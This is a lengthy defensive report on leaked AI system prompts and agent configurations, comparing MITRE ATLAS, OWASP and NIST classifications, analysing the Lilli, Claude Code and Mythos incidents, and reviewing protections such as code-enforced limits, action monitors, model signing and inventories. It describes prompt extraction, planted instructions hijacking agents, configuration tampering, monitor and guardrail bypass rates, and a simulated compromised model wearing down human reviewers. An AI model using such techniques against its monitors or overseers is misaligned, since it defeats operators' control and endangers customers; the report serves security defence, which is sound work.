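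The same code therefore applies whether a customer talks the bank's assistant into repeating its prompt or an intruder copies the prompt from a database. The bank would need a different fix in each case, but can't tell from the code which one it needs.

In October 2025, MITRE added more detailed entries on agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped write the first 14. Several of those cover agent configuration. An attacker might look for the knowledge built into an agent, the definitions of its tools and the events that activate it, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). An attacker can use such details to choose targets, and can sometimes get them by asking the agent which tools it has, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*.

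The entries that matter most for a leaked configuration are these:

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) | Learns the model's instructions or special keywords | Reads the transfer rule |
| Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014) | Works out the general type of model | Recognises a Larkspur model |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Learns which tools and services the agent can use | Finds the transfer function |
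| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Takes keys stored with the agent's settings | Steals the payments key |
| Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | Obtains the prompt, which may have commercial value | Copies the whole prompt |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes instructions, tools or safety settings | Deletes the transfer limit |

Two of these entries can describe the same event. Under AML.T0069, the system prompt is information that helps with a later attack. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract LLM System Prompt* stresses that a prompt can be valuable intellectual property, so stealing it may be the attacker's whole purpose. If a rival copied the bank's prompt to build a similar assistant, the bank would have lost something even if nobody ever attacked its customers.

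ATLAS is more useful for reconstructing an attack than for ranking weaknesses. Its entry on discovering an agent's configuration applies regardless of how well the operator protected the configuration or whether the attacker later achieved anything.

### NIST's taxonomy for research and testing

NIST's AI 100-2, the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives researchers and standards writers a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, damage its integrity, breach privacy or, with generative AI, get around restrictions on its use.

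Supply-chain attacks in this taxonomy mainly involve poisoned data and poisoned models. OWASP's category is much broader and also covers a bad licence or an outdated package. Unit 42's attack fits both classifications, because it delivers a malicious model. But the taxonomy is a poor guide to the ordinary software flaw that let CodeWall's agent into McKinsey's database, since that attack did not involve a model.

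A leaked configuration can be the result of a privacy attack, such as prompt extraction, or part of the knowledge that a later attacker starts with.

OWASP's new edition doesn't connect its entries to this taxonomy. Invicti lists nine outside frameworks that the edition covers, including MITRE ATLAS and two other NIST publications, but not AI 100-2. A company that uses all three systems would have to work out some of the matches itself.

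### Three cases in three systems

The table applies the published definitions to the leaks at McKinsey and Anthropic and to the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. The placements are a matter of judgement and do not come from the three organisations. The OWASP codes are from the 2026 edition.

| Case | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) for the readable prompts; the database flaw is an ordinary web weakness | AML.T0069 and AML.T0084 for reading the settings; AML.T0081 if anyone had changed them | A privacy breach, with a threat to integrity because the prompts were reportedly writable |
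| Claude Code | A partial match with LLM08, because the code contained system prompts | No technique for Anthropic's mistake; AML.T0069 for an attacker who then studied the prompts | More knowledge for attackers, without an attack on the model |
| Mythos | Supply Chain (LLM04) for the LiteLLM compromise; the misuse of a contractor's access fits less well | Supply-chain compromise for LiteLLM, then the use of a valid account | No close match, because the group used a working model without permission |

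Lilli is the easiest case to classify, but no single entry covers all of it. The database flaw explains how the agent got in, Hidden Context Exposure describes what it could read, and AML.T0081 describes what an attacker could have done next. Using only one of these codes would leave out either the cause or the most serious possible harm.

The Claude Code leak fits poorly into OWASP's new category, which SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* defines as hidden context that an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs. Anthropic published the code by accident, so nobody had to do any of those things. Much of what leaked was also program code rather than text that the model receives. For example, the logic that decides when to ask for permission may never enter the model's input.

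The hardest part of the Mythos case to classify is its uncertain link to the Mercor breach. If details from that breach did help the group find the model, an attack on one supplier made another supplier's access more useful. None of the three classification systems has an obvious single entry for that combination.

### Vulnerability, reconnaissance or consequence?

In its 2025 entry, OWASP calls system prompt leakage a vulnerability but also says the prompt should not be considered a secret. If the prompt isn't secret, reading it can't be much of a failure by itself. In the new edition, OWASP addresses this ambiguity by treating exposure as an amplifier, meaning that it makes other weaknesses worse.

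The severity of a leak depends on the rest of the system. SecureFlag describes a range from informational, when the hidden text contains no secrets or security rules, to critical, when it contains credentials or the application relies on its secrecy to control access. Suppose two banks leak the same prompt, including a phrase that branch staff use to approve large transfers. At the first bank, the payments system also checks the employee's login, so the phrase alone is little use to an outsider. At the second, anyone who types the phrase gets approval. OWASP's approach would rate the second leak as far more serious.

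Both would count as the same reconnaissance step under ATLAS. That is reasonable for an investigator, who wants to know what the attacker learned and might try next, but less helpful to a manager deciding which of the two banks needs urgent repairs.

SecureFlag links Hidden Context Exposure to CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised person. CWE is MITRE's list of software and hardware weaknesses, so the same leak can be an attacker's technique in one MITRE catalogue and a product's weakness in another. The two entries are compatible because one describes the attacker's action and the other describes the failure that made it possible.

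The sharper disagreement is about leaks that give an attacker useful details but break no rule by themselves. SecureFlag gives the example of someone who extracts an agent's tool names and parameters. No credential has leaked and no policy has failed, but the attacker now knows which functions to target. A developer might close the report as harmless, while an ATLAS analyst would log it as the first stage of an attack, and a tester using NIST's terms would repeat the security tests assuming the attacker has these details. The measured results for prompts and tools support repeating the tests, because the benefit of such details varied widely with the attacker's skill and the system's other defences.

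## Should a configuration be treated as a secret?

A developer who calls a leaked list of tool names harmless is assuming that the system stays safe when attackers can read the list. Security specialists disagree about whether operators should design systems to stay safe after such a leak or focus on keeping the configuration hidden.

### OWASP's case against relying on secrecy

OWASP argues that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. People who use an application and study its answers can work out many of its restrictions without seeing the prompt's wording. The extraction tests broadly support this for real products. Prompt injection can also make a model ignore its instructions, so the bank can't rely on its prompt to control the model even if the wording stays hidden.

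OWASP therefore wants developers to keep keys, database names, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt. Ordinary program code should enforce limits, because it behaves predictably and auditors can check it. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access it needs. The bank could have one agent that answers questions about opening hours and cannot call the transfer function. An attacker who read that agent's prompt, or even took control of the agent, couldn't send money.

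OWASP's entry is not entirely consistent, since it also says that internal decision-making rules "should be kept confidential" and gives a transaction limit as an example. Developers can follow both pieces of advice by moving sensitive rules into program code and writing the rest of the prompt as if outsiders will read it. But some rules have to stay in the prompt for the model to work as intended.

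### Crown jewels and trade secrets

CodeWall, whose agent broke into McKinsey's Lilli, calls prompts "the new Crown Jewel assets". It says companies keep prompts in databases and settings files, rarely with access controls, version history or monitoring for changes, but it offers no survey to show that these protections are rare.

Most of the harms that CodeWall describes require an attacker to change the prompts. Someone who could only read Lilli's instructions could not have used them to give consultants bad financial advice. This suggests that protecting prompts from tampering matters more than keeping them secret. CodeWall calls both the prompts and McKinsey's research documents "crown jewels", but its concern about the documents is that outsiders could read them.

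Prompts can also have commercial value. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept in *AISPA* that secrecy is partly legitimate because it protects proprietary design and makes attacks harder. It's unclear how much a rival would gain from a copy. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers, found repeated reports that a prompt's effects vary with the model, the subject and small changes in phrasing, so a rival using a different model might have to redo much of the testing. Commercial value may justify keeping a prompt private, but it doesn't show that publishing the prompt would put customers at risk.

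### Kerckhoffs's principle

OWASP's position resembles a much older rule about ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines. The key stayed secret, and the third requirement was that users could remember it without notes and change it whenever they liked.

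His reason was that even if every clerk is loyal, the enemy may capture equipment in any battle, and the risk grows as more people carry it. An army would therefore have to restrict a secret system to a few senior commanders.

Kerckhoffs’ principle is that a system should be designed as if the enemy already had a copy, though nobody has to publish it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends this to security in general, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

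Kerckhoffs's worry about how many people share a secret applies well to system prompts. The bank's product team, its database and its model provider all hold copies, and so does any reseller in between. The payments system can also meet his second requirement. The bank could publish the €5,000 limit and the name of the transfer function, and an outsider without the secret key still couldn't make a transfer.

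### A model's rules have no key

A cipher turns a message m into an encrypted text c = E(k, m). The enemy may know the method E but not the key k. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a key leaks, the users choose another at random and keep the same method.

An assistant's answer is y = f(LLM(x | θ)), where θ is the system prompt, and nothing in this formula works like the key k. After a leak the bank could reword θ, but the new version would need mostly the same rules because the bank's products and legal duties would not have changed, so most of what the attacker had learned would still be true. A guardrail threshold looks more like a key, since the bank can change it in a minute. But there are only 36 two-decimal values from 0.60 to 0.95, and every change affects how many honest customers the guardrail blocks.

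Models also make mistakes that attackers can look for. OWASP recommends detecting harmful content outside the main model, but the outside system is usually another classifier that also makes errors. Program code can check that a transfer is below €5,000, but it can't reliably judge whether a customer's story about a stolen card is true or whether an answer amounts to investment advice. An attacker who has read the rules on such matters may find a mistake sooner. In Uber's test, the allowlist helped attackers more than details of the architecture or the model did.

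Disclosure can therefore harm the defender even in a well-designed system. How much depends on how the defender uses the extra time that secrecy provides. Suppose an attacker needs 40 attempts to find a gap without the rules and 15 with them. Keeping the rules private stops this attacker if the bank closes accounts after 20 suspicious messages. If the bank doesn't monitor messages, the attacker just has to send 25 more.

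### What Anthropic and xAI publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI developers and credits only Anthropic and xAI with publishing system prompts for their leading products.

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The page gives no reason for publishing prompts, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*, the employee who announced the policy gave none either.

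Even partial texts let outsiders notice changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two versions of Claude Fable. He found a long new section on copyright, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He also found that the newer model described rules for ending abusive conversations that weren't in its published prompt. The model attributed them to extra instructions for particular features. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it leaves some versions unpublished. Willison adds that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its Claude Code and Cowork products.

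xAI has given reasons. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of its Grok chatbot on X without authorisation. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball salaries, as CNBC Africa reported. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had a broader reason. In a post that has since disappeared, he wrote that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

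Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic messages. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces changes from xAI's public record, which show that the company removed, added and rewrote instructions about political incorrectness within a week. But the record was incomplete. xAI blamed the episode partly on a sentence about not being afraid to offend people, and Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

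It is unclear whether xAI has kept this up. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

### What users lose when rules are hidden

Customers may never notice an instruction to mislead them, whereas a refusal can at least show them that a rule exists. Lin and colleagues examined 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They judged that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction against users' interests. One such instruction barred the assistant from ever saying that it was an AI. Another required the assistant to use a user's personal information in its answers without explaining where the information came from.

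Some of these judgements are debatable. The researchers count a ban on discussing emotional topics as a problem, because the assistant must refuse to offer support even if the user persists. In a coding tool, a narrower ban might be reasonable. The 40% figure also describes what developers wrote, not what the products did. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who read prompts without testing behaviour may get a false sense of control, because models don't follow instructions consistently.

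Users seem to want transparency about system prompts but accept security as a reason to limit it. In a survey of 109 people for *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 67.9% definitely wanted transparency, 21.1% said it depended on the situation and 11% wanted none. Lin and colleagues cite the survey as showing that nearly 90% demand more transparency, which is true only if those who said it depended are counted as wanting it. In the same survey, 72.5% accepted security risk as a valid argument against disclosure, while far fewer accepted protecting a company's brand.

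A company can also disclose its prompts privately. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review them in confidence before a product's release and that the results be made public. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models similarly give evaluators the system prompt. But the code doesn't require a record of later changes, as Neumann and colleagues point out, so an evaluator's copy may soon be out of date. Sharing the text with auditors also increases the number of people who hold it, which was Kerckhoffs's objection to secret systems.

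### Judging each part separately

In May 2025, xAI responded to an unauthorised change to its system prompt by making the prompt public. If the public can see the approved prompt, an unauthorised change is easier to spot, provided the published copy matches the one in use. OWASP's view that prompts aren't secrets is compatible with CodeWall's demand for access controls and version history, because OWASP's view is mainly about who can read a prompt (confidentiality), while CodeWall's demand is mainly about who can change it (integrity). The table lists confidentiality and integrity separately for each part of the bank's configuration.

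| Part | If an outsider reads it | If an outsider changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | They may be able to use the bank's services | Transfers may fail or go through another account |
| Endpoints | They know where to try to connect | Customers' messages may go to another server |
| Prompt text | They learn the rules and any exceptions | The assistant may mislead every customer |
| Model identity | They can practise on the base model, if it is public | A different model may answer customers |
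| Dataset sources | They know where to plant examples | The next version may learn bad behaviour |
| Thresholds | They gain little unless they can also see scores | The guardrail may stop blocking anything |
| Filter rules | They learn what an acceptable request looks like | Forbidden requests may get through |

The right-hand column supports CodeWall in every row. The left-hand column is where the positions differ.

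**Credentials** should be secret, and everyone in this debate agrees. They are the closest equivalent to Kerckhoffs's key. Kerckhoffs warned that armies shouldn't count on being able to change keys during a long campaign. The bank will also have trouble changing a key if its developers have copied it into a dozen programs.

OWASP's position is stronger for **endpoints**. Hiding Lilli's documentation would only have made its unprotected endpoints harder to find. The bank can keep the name of its test server private, but the server must still be safe if somebody guesses the name.

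The prompt text should usually be safe to publish once the bank has moved exceptions, such as the waiver for payments approved by a branch, into code that checks them. The bank may still keep the text private for commercial reasons, but customers then have a fair claim to a summary or an independent audit.

**Model identity** is harder to classify. The bank can't replace its base model as easily as a password, which is a reason to keep it secret, but fingerprinting may reveal the model family anyway. The bank could reasonably name the developer in public and give the version only to auditors and others who need it to check for flaws.

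The bank has a duty to tell customers if their chats are among the **dataset sources** it uses to train models, even though an attacker could then learn where to plant examples. Random selection can provide some of the protection that secrecy would. If the bank trained on a randomly chosen tenth of its chats, an attacker would have to plant about ten times as many examples to get the same number into the training data, even if they knew how the selection worked.

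**Thresholds** warrant modest secrecy. Customers gain little from knowing that the threshold is 0.80, and the bank loses nothing by hiding it. Keeping the scores private matters more.

Apart from credentials, detailed filter rules have the strongest case for secrecy. They cover judgements that program code can't make, and the bank can't replace them with an equivalent set after a leak. But the public also has an interest in them, because a filter can block legitimate questions without anyone outside the bank knowing why. The bank could publish the categories it blocks and a way to appeal, while showing the full lists only to testers.

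## What protections limit the harm, and what should follow a leak?

Secrecy can delay a leak, but the bank should expect that somebody will eventually read parts of its configuration. It can design the assistant so that those parts are of little use to whoever reads them, check what its suppliers deliver, and decide in advance what to do after a leak.

### Taking decisions away from the model

The most important design change is to let the model request an action but leave the decision to ordinary program code. In the bank's assistant, the model asks to send an amount a from an account s. The payments program takes the customer's identity u from the login session, not from anything the model wrote, and looks up d, the total the customer has already sent that day. It makes the transfer only if

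a + d ≤ 5,000 and s belongs to u.

The program has to include d, because otherwise a customer could get round the limit with two transfers of €4,000.

The program adds the secret key only after a request has passed. The model never receives the key, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. The bank should also follow the rule of least privilege, giving each tool and key only the access its job requires. In the VeriGrey tests, restricting an agent's tools stopped most attacks with little loss in its ordinary work.

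Every endpoint should check who is calling and what that caller is allowed to access. The second check was apparently missing in the Mythos case. A longer, random address would have been harder to guess, but addresses also appear in logs, settings files and suppliers' records.

### A test of enforcement outside the model

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared this kind of enforcement with defences that depend on a model's judgement. Their agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that could send emails, delete files or change the settings of industrial equipment. Each attack planted an instruction in something the agent read. A separate program then judged whether the agent had done anything the user's request didn't authorise.

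Some of the defences were monitors, programs that check each action the model proposes before a tool carries it out. The researchers tried four, from a plain list of allowed tools to one that permitted only the exact actions a task required and stopped confidential data from leaving. They ran everything on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks per defence and model:

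| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Protective instruction in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| The same, with outside text marked as data | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Outside text marked as data, plus a detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Monitor: list of allowed tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
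| Monitor: simple checks on each request | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Monitor: stricter checks on each request | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Monitor: only the actions the task requires | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |
| Strictest monitor, marking and detector together | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The strictest monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. All 14 involved the same task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker got it to write something false. The monitor worked even though the models usually followed the attacker's instructions, proposing the forbidden action in 64% and 84% of attacks. It also helped the smaller model with ordinary work by blocking the unauthorised actions that model often tried to take even without an attack.

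The near-zero results are partly due to the test's design, because the monitor and the judging program used the same list of permitted actions, so their verdicts could hardly differ. A bank would have to write its own list and would probably leave something out. In a simulation of a fully compromised model, the average harm with a complete policy was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10. It rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 at 40%.

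The quality of the code matters too. The researchers wrote 33 versions of their attacks that disguised a forbidden request in different ways. On their own, the simple checks would have let through 18 of them, the stricter checks six and the strictest monitor one. The table doesn't show this gap between simple and stricter checks because the attacks on the real models didn't use such disguises.

### Does a protective instruction do anything?

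In one of the paper's results, protective instructions in the prompt look almost useless. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time without such an instruction and 99.5% of the time with one. Aljumaily and colleagues call this instruction an "in-prompt guardrail", although it is part of the prompt and not a separate filter.

The figures come from simulated attacks based on measured success rates. The researchers measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B obeyed six styles of planted instruction, testing each style on 24 samples with the protective instruction and 24 without. The most effective style worked in 12 samples without the protective instruction and 11 with it. At a 50% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The simulated figures are slightly lower because they allow for uncertainty in the measured rates. That uncertainty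 is large, since 12 successes in 24 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 69%. A difference of one success between such small samples is very weak evidence of the protective instruction's effect, and even a moderate benefit would be hard to see over ten attempts.

The runs with real agents are better evidence. On the larger model, the instruction cut the attack success rate from 86% to 55%. From those runs, the researchers calculated that an attacker who chose the best style and tried ten times would succeed 85% of the time with the instruction and 100% without it. An instruction is therefore worth having, but a bank can't depend on it to protect money.

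The detector's perfect score on the larger model also calls for caution, because the researchers used fixed attacks and didn't try to design any that would fool it. They cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers also didn't test a leading commercial model, and the rates could be very different on one, but a correct limit in the payments program would hold whichever model the bank used.

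### What these protections cost

Stricter designs can prevent an agent from doing useful work. Aljumaily and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't change the plan. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces from the earlier tests, with a provable security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

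Filters are easier to add to an existing assistant. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three layers on assistants that search documents: a content filter, a more carefully structured prompt and a check on the answer. Over 847 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 73.2% to 41.0% with the filter alone, 23.4% with the filter and the new prompt, and 8.7% with all three layers. Together, the three layers wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless documents, kept 94.3% of the models' normal performance and added about 2% to GPT-4's response time.

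All seven models date from around 2023, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defences. Ramakrishnan and Balaji also assumed an attacker who knew how such assistants generally work but not how the target was configured. Their 8.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker who has read a leaked configuration could do.

Some decisions are too subtle for fixed rules. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant to pay an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. The transfer is within the limit, comes from the right account and matches what the customer asked for. The bank could show the recipient's name on a screen the model can't alter and ask the customer to confirm there.

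Human confirmation doesn't work well as the only defence. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model kept sending requests to a human reviewer and eventually got a severe action approved every time. Automatically refusing all requests after the first one or two in each task cut the average harm from 10 to between 2.25 and 4.4. The researchers made assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire and did not test real people, so the exact numbers matter less than the idea of a limit.

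### Rewriting the bank's weakest settings

The changes below would protect the bank even if an attacker had read the whole table:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | What a reader still gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rule | Only the prompt enforces the €5,000 limit | The payments program also enforces it | The limit, which any customer can learn |
| Tool | One permanent key can move money from any account | The key expires within minutes and works only for the logged-in customer | A key that has probably expired |
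| Endpoint name | Anyone who finds `assist-staging-2` can use it | Staff must log in, and the test copy contains only invented accounts | The address of a login page |
| Package list | The build tool also looks for `bank-ledger-client` in the public registry | The tool fetches it only from the bank's private registry | A name that won't work on the bank's build machines |

The main drawback is that the limit now exists in both the prompt and the payments program, so the bank has to change both together. If it raises the limit only in the prompt, the assistant will offer transfers that the program rejects. That would annoy customers, but it's much safer than the program allowing transfers that only the prompt forbids.

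### Pinning versions and protecting names

The bank can pin a component by recording the exact version it has approved, along with a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one byte of the file does. If an attacker took over the abandoned `LarkspurLabs` account and uploaded another model under the old name, the hash wouldn't match and the bank's software could reject the download. Pinning an earlier version of Axios would also have protected a build from the two malicious ones.

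NCSC-NZ's joint guidance recommends keeping a registry of model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and repeating the tests for each new version. This takes work, and a component pinned to an approved version doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so pinning is only safe if someone regularly reviews new versions. For example, a developer who had pinned Claude Code at 2.0.64 would have kept the flaw that version 2.0.65 removed.

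Dependency confusion needs a separate fix. On npm, the bank can put its internal packages under a scope, a prefix under which only its owner can publish, as in `@anthropic-ai/claude-code`. This is better than reserving the name `bank-ledger-client` with an empty package in the public registry, which would reveal the name to everyone and have to be repeated for every internal package. The bank should also set its build tools to fetch internal packages only from its private registry, which would protect it even if an attacker had already registered the name.

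### Checking a release before it goes out

Anthropic and Apple both appear to have released files by accident. An automated check could compare the finished package with a list of expected files and stop the release if it finds anything else. The check has to examine the finished package because build software can add files that aren't in the developers' folder, as Anthropic's did.

The check could also look for keys, instruction files and sudden changes in size, which would have made a 59.8 MB debugging file hard to miss. The case for such checks is based on these incidents and ordinary engineering practice, not on a measured reduction in leaks. They take little effort to run, but developers may learn to dismiss them if they keep blocking legitimate releases.

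### What a signature proves

A hash protects the bank only if it got the correct hash from somewhere it trusts. Digital signatures help with this. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing software first calculates a hash for every file in a model and lists them in a manifest:

M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))}.

The developer signs a list of the model files' hashes with a private key. The bank recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and uses the matching public key to check the signature. An attacker could alter the weights and put the new hash in the list, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key.

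A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them, but not that the model is safe. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the signature will still be valid. NCSC-NZ likewise warns that such checks verify a file only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign whatever they like, and an old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature.

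The bank must also specify whose signature it expects. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. If the bank accepted any valid signature, the attacker who took over `LarkspurLabs` could sign the malicious model with their own key.

### Signed models and prompts in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the main project for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first full release in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal specification that followed in June. The specification works with models of any format or size. OpenSSF says developers can use their own keys, certificates or Sigstore, a free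 signing service.

At least one large supplier, NVIDIA, says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, the latest release of the signing software listed in May 2026 was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers classed as alpha, an early stage of development.

Signing also does little for the many operators who rent a closed model and never receive its files. They might want proof of which model version produced each answer, but Sharif claims in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no system in production provides this. The draft is one person's submission, not an agreed standard.

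Google (2025) plans to extend model signing to datasets and other related files. The bank can already sign its prompts, because ordinary signing software works on any file. After two people approved a new prompt, the release system would sign it, and the assistant would load only prompts with a valid signature. If an intruder like CodeWall's agent then rewrote the prompt in the database, the assistant would not load the new text.

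This works only if the signing key and the checking code are somewhere the intruder can't reach. The bank also can't sign all the text the model receives, because retrieved documents and customers' messages change each time. Signing protects the fixed instructions from tampering, but anyone who gets into the database can still read them.

### What goes into an AI inventory

The bank can use hashes and signatures to check whether a component has changed, but it also needs to know which components it has. An ordinary software bill of materials lists the packages in a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and 16 other organisations, updates what these lists should contain, which now includes hashes, licences and the author's digital signature. CISA names SPDX and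 CycloneDX as the two widely used formats, and says organisations should accept any format that is widely used and works with others.

The July 2026 document covers AI software but adds no fields specific to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) provides those in its May guidance, grouped into seven clusters: the inventory itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For the bank, the model entry could include Larkspur-8B's hash and the stages of fine-tuning. The dataset entry would describe where the customer chats came from and how sensitive they are. Other entries could cover endpoints and the filters on inputs and outputs.

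The guidance has no separate field for system prompts. The bank could still record them, since CISA allows an inventory to include configuration files that matter for security. A hash of each approved prompt would let staff check that the live copy matches without putting the prompt's text in the inventory.

The author's signature on an inventory shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is accurate or complete. Sharif similarly complains that both formats can record that one model came from another but offer no cryptographic proof. If a contractor tuned the bank's assistant from a different base and wrote "Larkspur-8B" in the inventory, the format alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

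An inventory doesn't protect anything by itself. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises connecting it to tools that look for known flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw in a package, the bank could then search for affected systems in minutes instead of asking every team. Keeping the inventory current takes work, because CISA expects a new one with every software release.

### How binding is the official guidance?

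Most of this guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the G7 document with the binding duties in the EU AI Act but says the document could help companies meet some of them. For ordinary software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers of digital products to include an inventory in their technical documentation.

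The official documents also differ in what they cover. In May 2025, the NSA and partner agencies published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). NCSC-NZ's joint guidance of March 2026 uses NIST's taxonomy to label the risks from poisoned data and altered models.

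ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal European standard with 13 principles. The seventh is to secure the supply chain and the eighth is to document data, models and prompts, so the standard covers the part of the configuration that the G7 inventory leaves out. According to AI News, it also requires organisations to securely dispose of data and configuration details when they shut down a system, which would include the settings on a forgotten test server.

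### Who should see the inventory?

A complete inventory would give an attacker most of the information in the bank's table, apart from the prompt text and the key. It would list the base model, the filters, the endpoints and every package with its version. Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that software names alone can help an attacker find flaws.

Hiding the inventory from everyone would defeat its purpose. CISA says it should promptly reach those who need it, and that access controls may keep out unauthorised parties but shouldn't obstruct authorised ones. If a hospital's copy of the inventory left out a flawed package in its software, the hospital would wrongly conclude that the flaw didn't affect it. CISA therefore wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and to give recipients a way to ask about removed security details.

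The bank could decide who sees each entry in the inventory according to who has to act on it. Its own security team needs everything, and auditors may need the full list under a confidentiality agreement. The guardrail vendor needs only the entries for its own product. Customers don't install any of the bank's software, so they gain nothing from seeing package versions. The bank should store the inventory separately from the assistant, so that an intruder who breaks into one doesn't automatically get the other.

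### After a leak

NCSC-NZ tells organisations to keep an incident response plan for their AI supply chain but doesn't set out its steps. The order below is a judgement based on how quickly attackers can use each kind of information. Different people can work on different steps at the same time.

1. **Find out what leaked.** The bank should close the route, save the logs and establish what the intruder could reach, what they opened and what they copied. It also needs to know whether they could change anything. Until the logs show otherwise, it should assume the intruder read everything within reach. This is standard practice in incident response, and the continuing uncertainty about Lilli's 95 configurations illustrates what happens when outsiders can't separate those questions.

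2. **Replace credentials.** The bank should cancel any key that may have leaked without waiting for the full investigation. Deleting it from a file isn't enough, because Wiz found working secrets in deleted copies and old versions of code. Staff should then check how anyone used the key from the day it became exposed, which may be long before the day they noticed. There is direct evidence for acting fast, since thieves tried some of the bait keys in Dragos' test within hours.

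3. **Compare the live configuration with a trusted copy.** The comparison should cover prompts, thresholds, tool descriptions, chat templates and model files, and the trusted copy must come from a system the intruder couldn't reach. If anything differs, the bank should restore it and review what the assistant told customers in the meantime. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt shows that tampering happens, although no leak is known to have caused it. How well this step works depends on preparation, because a bank that never saved an approved version has nothing to compare.

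4. **Retest exposed rules and replace what fails.** The bank should give the leaked rules to its own testers, let them attack the assistant, and rewrite the rules they manage to get round. Any exceptions in the prompt should move into program code. Uber's test of informed attackers supports this step, but nobody has measured how much a rewrite helps after a leak. If the tuned model itself leaked, retraining may be the only way to replace it, and testing will show whether that is worth the cost.

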